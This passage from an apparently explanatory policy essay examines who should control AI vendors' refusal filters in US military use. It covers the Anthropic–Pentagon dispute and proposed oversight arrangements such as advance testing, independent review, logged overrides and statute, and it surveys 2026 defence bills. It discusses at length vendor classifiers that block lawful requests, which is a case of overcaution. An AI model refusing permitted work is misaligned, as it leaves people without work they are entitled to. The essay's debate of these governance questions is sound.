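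It is unclear how much checking happens in a fast campaign. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn court declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. That is about one target every three minutes, although many people presumably shared the work. According to Axios, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" because a person without even a few seconds to think is only a rubber stamp.

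The danger of delay therefore justifies an immediate override for missile defence, but hardly for the analyst's project.

### The case for vendor limits

The company that trained a model has usually seen more of its failures than any customer has. Amodei relied on this when he said that current models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

The department can answer that its own tests of Claude Gov taught it things the vendor doesn't know. Knowing a product's weaknesses also gives the vendor a reason to warn the customer, which is different from stopping the customer. Altman seems to accept this division. According to Tillipman, he told OpenAI's staff that the Pentagon would listen to their technical expertise, but "You do not get to make operational decisions."

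But a customer in a hurry may ignore a warning, and in his January memorandum Hegseth told the department to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment". There is a reasonable case for writing the warning into the contract as a limit. However, this argument supports only one of Anthropic's two red lines, because the main worry with mass surveillance is that the model would do the job well.

For surveillance, the better argument for letting a vendor block lawful use is that the law lags behind the technology. The ACLU and CDT argue that Americans' existing protections are also weakly enforced, so strict limits on the government's use of AI are critical. One objection is that Congress should close gaps in the law. A vendor that closes one itself applies its own politics, and the next vendor's politics may be different. People who like Anthropic's surveillance limit might not accept a classifier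 that blocked lawful investigations of armed militias, or of tax fraud by technology companies.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that a vendor's limit, unlike a law, covers only that vendor's product, so the agency can use another model. That reply is strong while eight other companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but it would be much weaker if there were only one good model or if every vendor adopted the same limit.

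Businesses argue more generally that suppliers may choose what they sell and on what terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with three other associations, warns that if a dispute over commercial terms can lead to a security finding, companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. The associations also object to the government "compelling the company to alter its expressive product". Defence suppliers routinely accept terms that no ordinary customer would ask for, and a company that dislikes them can decline the work. But when Anthropic did roughly that by refusing the new terms, the department designated it a security risk.

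The associations' argument supports a vendor that declines to sell or bargains openly, but not one that agrees to "any lawful use" and then blocks lawful requests. If the contract does promise that the model will answer, respect for commercial terms favours the government.

Much of the other support for Anthropic is also limited to opposing the government's punishment of the company. Nearly two dozen former senior military officers and officials told the California court that government actions without a legal foundation weaken a military "grounded in the rule of law", according to Tech Policy Press. Former CIA director Michael Hayden signed a letter, quoted by Gizmodo, arguing that supply chain designations exist to stop infiltration by foreign adversaries. Someone could agree with both arguments and still think that no vendor should be able to block an officer's request.

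### The case against leaving it to either party

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to corporations making decisions in war "that are ultimately state obligations". She told The Intercept that these decisions include targeting recommendations and the guardrails that constrain a state's military. The laws of war bind the state. It can't hand a supplier its duty to protect civilians, and it remains responsible if the supplier's filter fails.

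Removing the vendor's guardrails today might leave very little in their place. But Khlaaf's objection also applies to a department that writes its own limits and can change them whenever it likes. If guardrails are a state obligation, the state has to set guardrails that bind the state itself.

Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion from procurement law. She thinks Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without formal legal review, as OpenAI and the department did in March. Her argument applies even to limits agreed beforehand, which most of the other arguments tend to support. The people in the analyst's file had no part in the negotiations and can't enforce the result.

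### Four ways to take the decision from both parties

Each of these arrangements would take some of the decision away from the vendor and the agency. They could also work together.

| Arrangement | Who could override what | What record would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance testing of refusals | Before the sale, the agency could reject the model and the vendor could decline to change it. Afterwards, neither could change the tested safeguards alone. | The test requests, the answers and the version tested |
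| Independent reviewer with clearance | The reviewer could lift the vendor's block or stop the agency's use. In an emergency, an officer could go ahead first. | A written decision, probably classified |
| Logged override | A named official could lift a block at once, and the vendor couldn't prevent it. | Who lifted the block, when, why and on what authority |
| Limits set by statute | Neither side could override the limit, unless the statute allowed waivers. | The public text, plus any waiver notices and logs it requires |

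Under advance testing, the agency would write several hundred requests that its lawyers had approved, including some close to the vendor's red lines, and run them before buying. If the classifier blocked the analyst's request, the two sides would argue about it before the sale, and the vendor could then change the classifier or the agency could buy something else. Testing can't anticipate every emergency, and a classifier that the vendor retrains each month may no longer behave as it did in the test. The contract would have to require a new test after each update, and perhaps bar updates during an operation.

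In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress already requires the department to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Congress set no performance thresholds, and the listed requirements don't mention refusals. The duty to assess covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a powerful model that a small intelligence team uses.

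**An independent reviewer.** Congress could create a small office outside the department, with staff cleared to read the blocked request and the lawyers' approval. The vendor would no longer have to judge a project it can't see. The reviewer should rule on whole projects, because an agency that gets a thousand false alarms a day couldn't send each one for review. Urgent cases could follow FISA, which lets the attorney general approve surveillance in an emergency and then apply to the court within seven days.

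The secret court approved the phone records programme after hearing only the government's side, which shows the risk of one-sided review. Since 2015 that court has been able to appoint outsiders with security clearances to argue for privacy, and a new reviewer would need a similar power. Its members would also need protection from dismissal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump fired its three Democratic members.

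Michael complained that Anthropic wanted the department to call the company each time it needed an exception. With a logged override, the officer would instead lift the block immediately and explain the decision later. The vendor could require someone to sign for the use but couldn't prevent it.

A close model for the reporting is in the 2026 act, which requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and it must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues suggest also requiring an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected. Without one, a temporary exception could continue for years without anyone in Congress noticing.

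A similar rule for filters could send each log entry to the department's inspector general and tell Congress whenever an official exempted a whole category of requests. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would add whistleblower protection and detailed records of how the military chose its targets, according to Gizmodo. Even with logging, a one-click override may become routine, and on an air-gapped network the agency's own administrators could switch off the log, so someone outside the agency would have to hold a copy. An inspector general may not be enough, because Trump fired the Pentagon's in the same month he fired the board members.

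Congress can change which uses are lawful by passing a statute. If it banned the use of AI to profile Americans from purchased data, a filter that stopped an analyst from doing so would no longer block a lawful use. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" would no longer permit that use either, whichever vendor held them. Congress could also forbid refusals, as GSA's first draft clause would have done.

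Department policy is a poor substitute because it can change quickly. In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Michael had told a Senate subcommittee in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected it to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

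The agency's lawyers would still be the first to interpret a statute. The statute would work better with a reviewer or a log, so that someone else could find out how the lawyers had interpreted it.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Several senators introduced bills on military AI during 2026. The simplest, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, consists mostly of three bans. It would prohibit the department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, to monitor or profile people in the United States in certain ways, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Her office argues in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". The defence secretary could waive the autonomous weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances, if the system's error rate was no higher than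 a human operator's.

A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed focuses on testing and certification. It would exempt some weapons that the secretary considers safer and more reliable than the alternatives, as long as people supervise them continuously and Congress is notified and doesn't object.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress nearly always passes. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems that a human can supervise and stop, records of how they selected targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. Just Security adds that the draft contains Slotkin's three bans without her waiver. Basumallik and colleagues are less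 sure how strict it is, because it leaves open whether the waiver in the department's existing directive would remain in force.

The draft may not help the people in the analyst's file much, because its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. It also supports military use of AI, and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

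The House version would require less. It would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and give the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, including procedures for identifying which commander is responsible for a use of force. ARI complained that the House draft did not strengthen human oversight requirements.

Neither NDAA text appears to settle who controls a vendor's filter. Just Security compares the Senate bills and both NDAA texts in detail and describes no provision on vendors' safeguards or refusals. The Senate draft gives the power to "intervene in, or terminate" a use of force to commanders and operators, not to the company that made the model. If the Senate draft became law, a filter might block fewer lawful uses, because some of those uses would become illegal. Contracts would still determine who controls the filter for uses that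 remained lawful.

The House passed its bill on July 22. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats were opposed because of the war with Iran and the level of spending, so AI doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. By mid-November the Senate still hadn't taken up its bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two bills, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports.

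If Congress doesn't enact the bill before January 3, 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won both chambers in November and would write the next bill. The Senate draft largely follows Reed's text, and he is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee.
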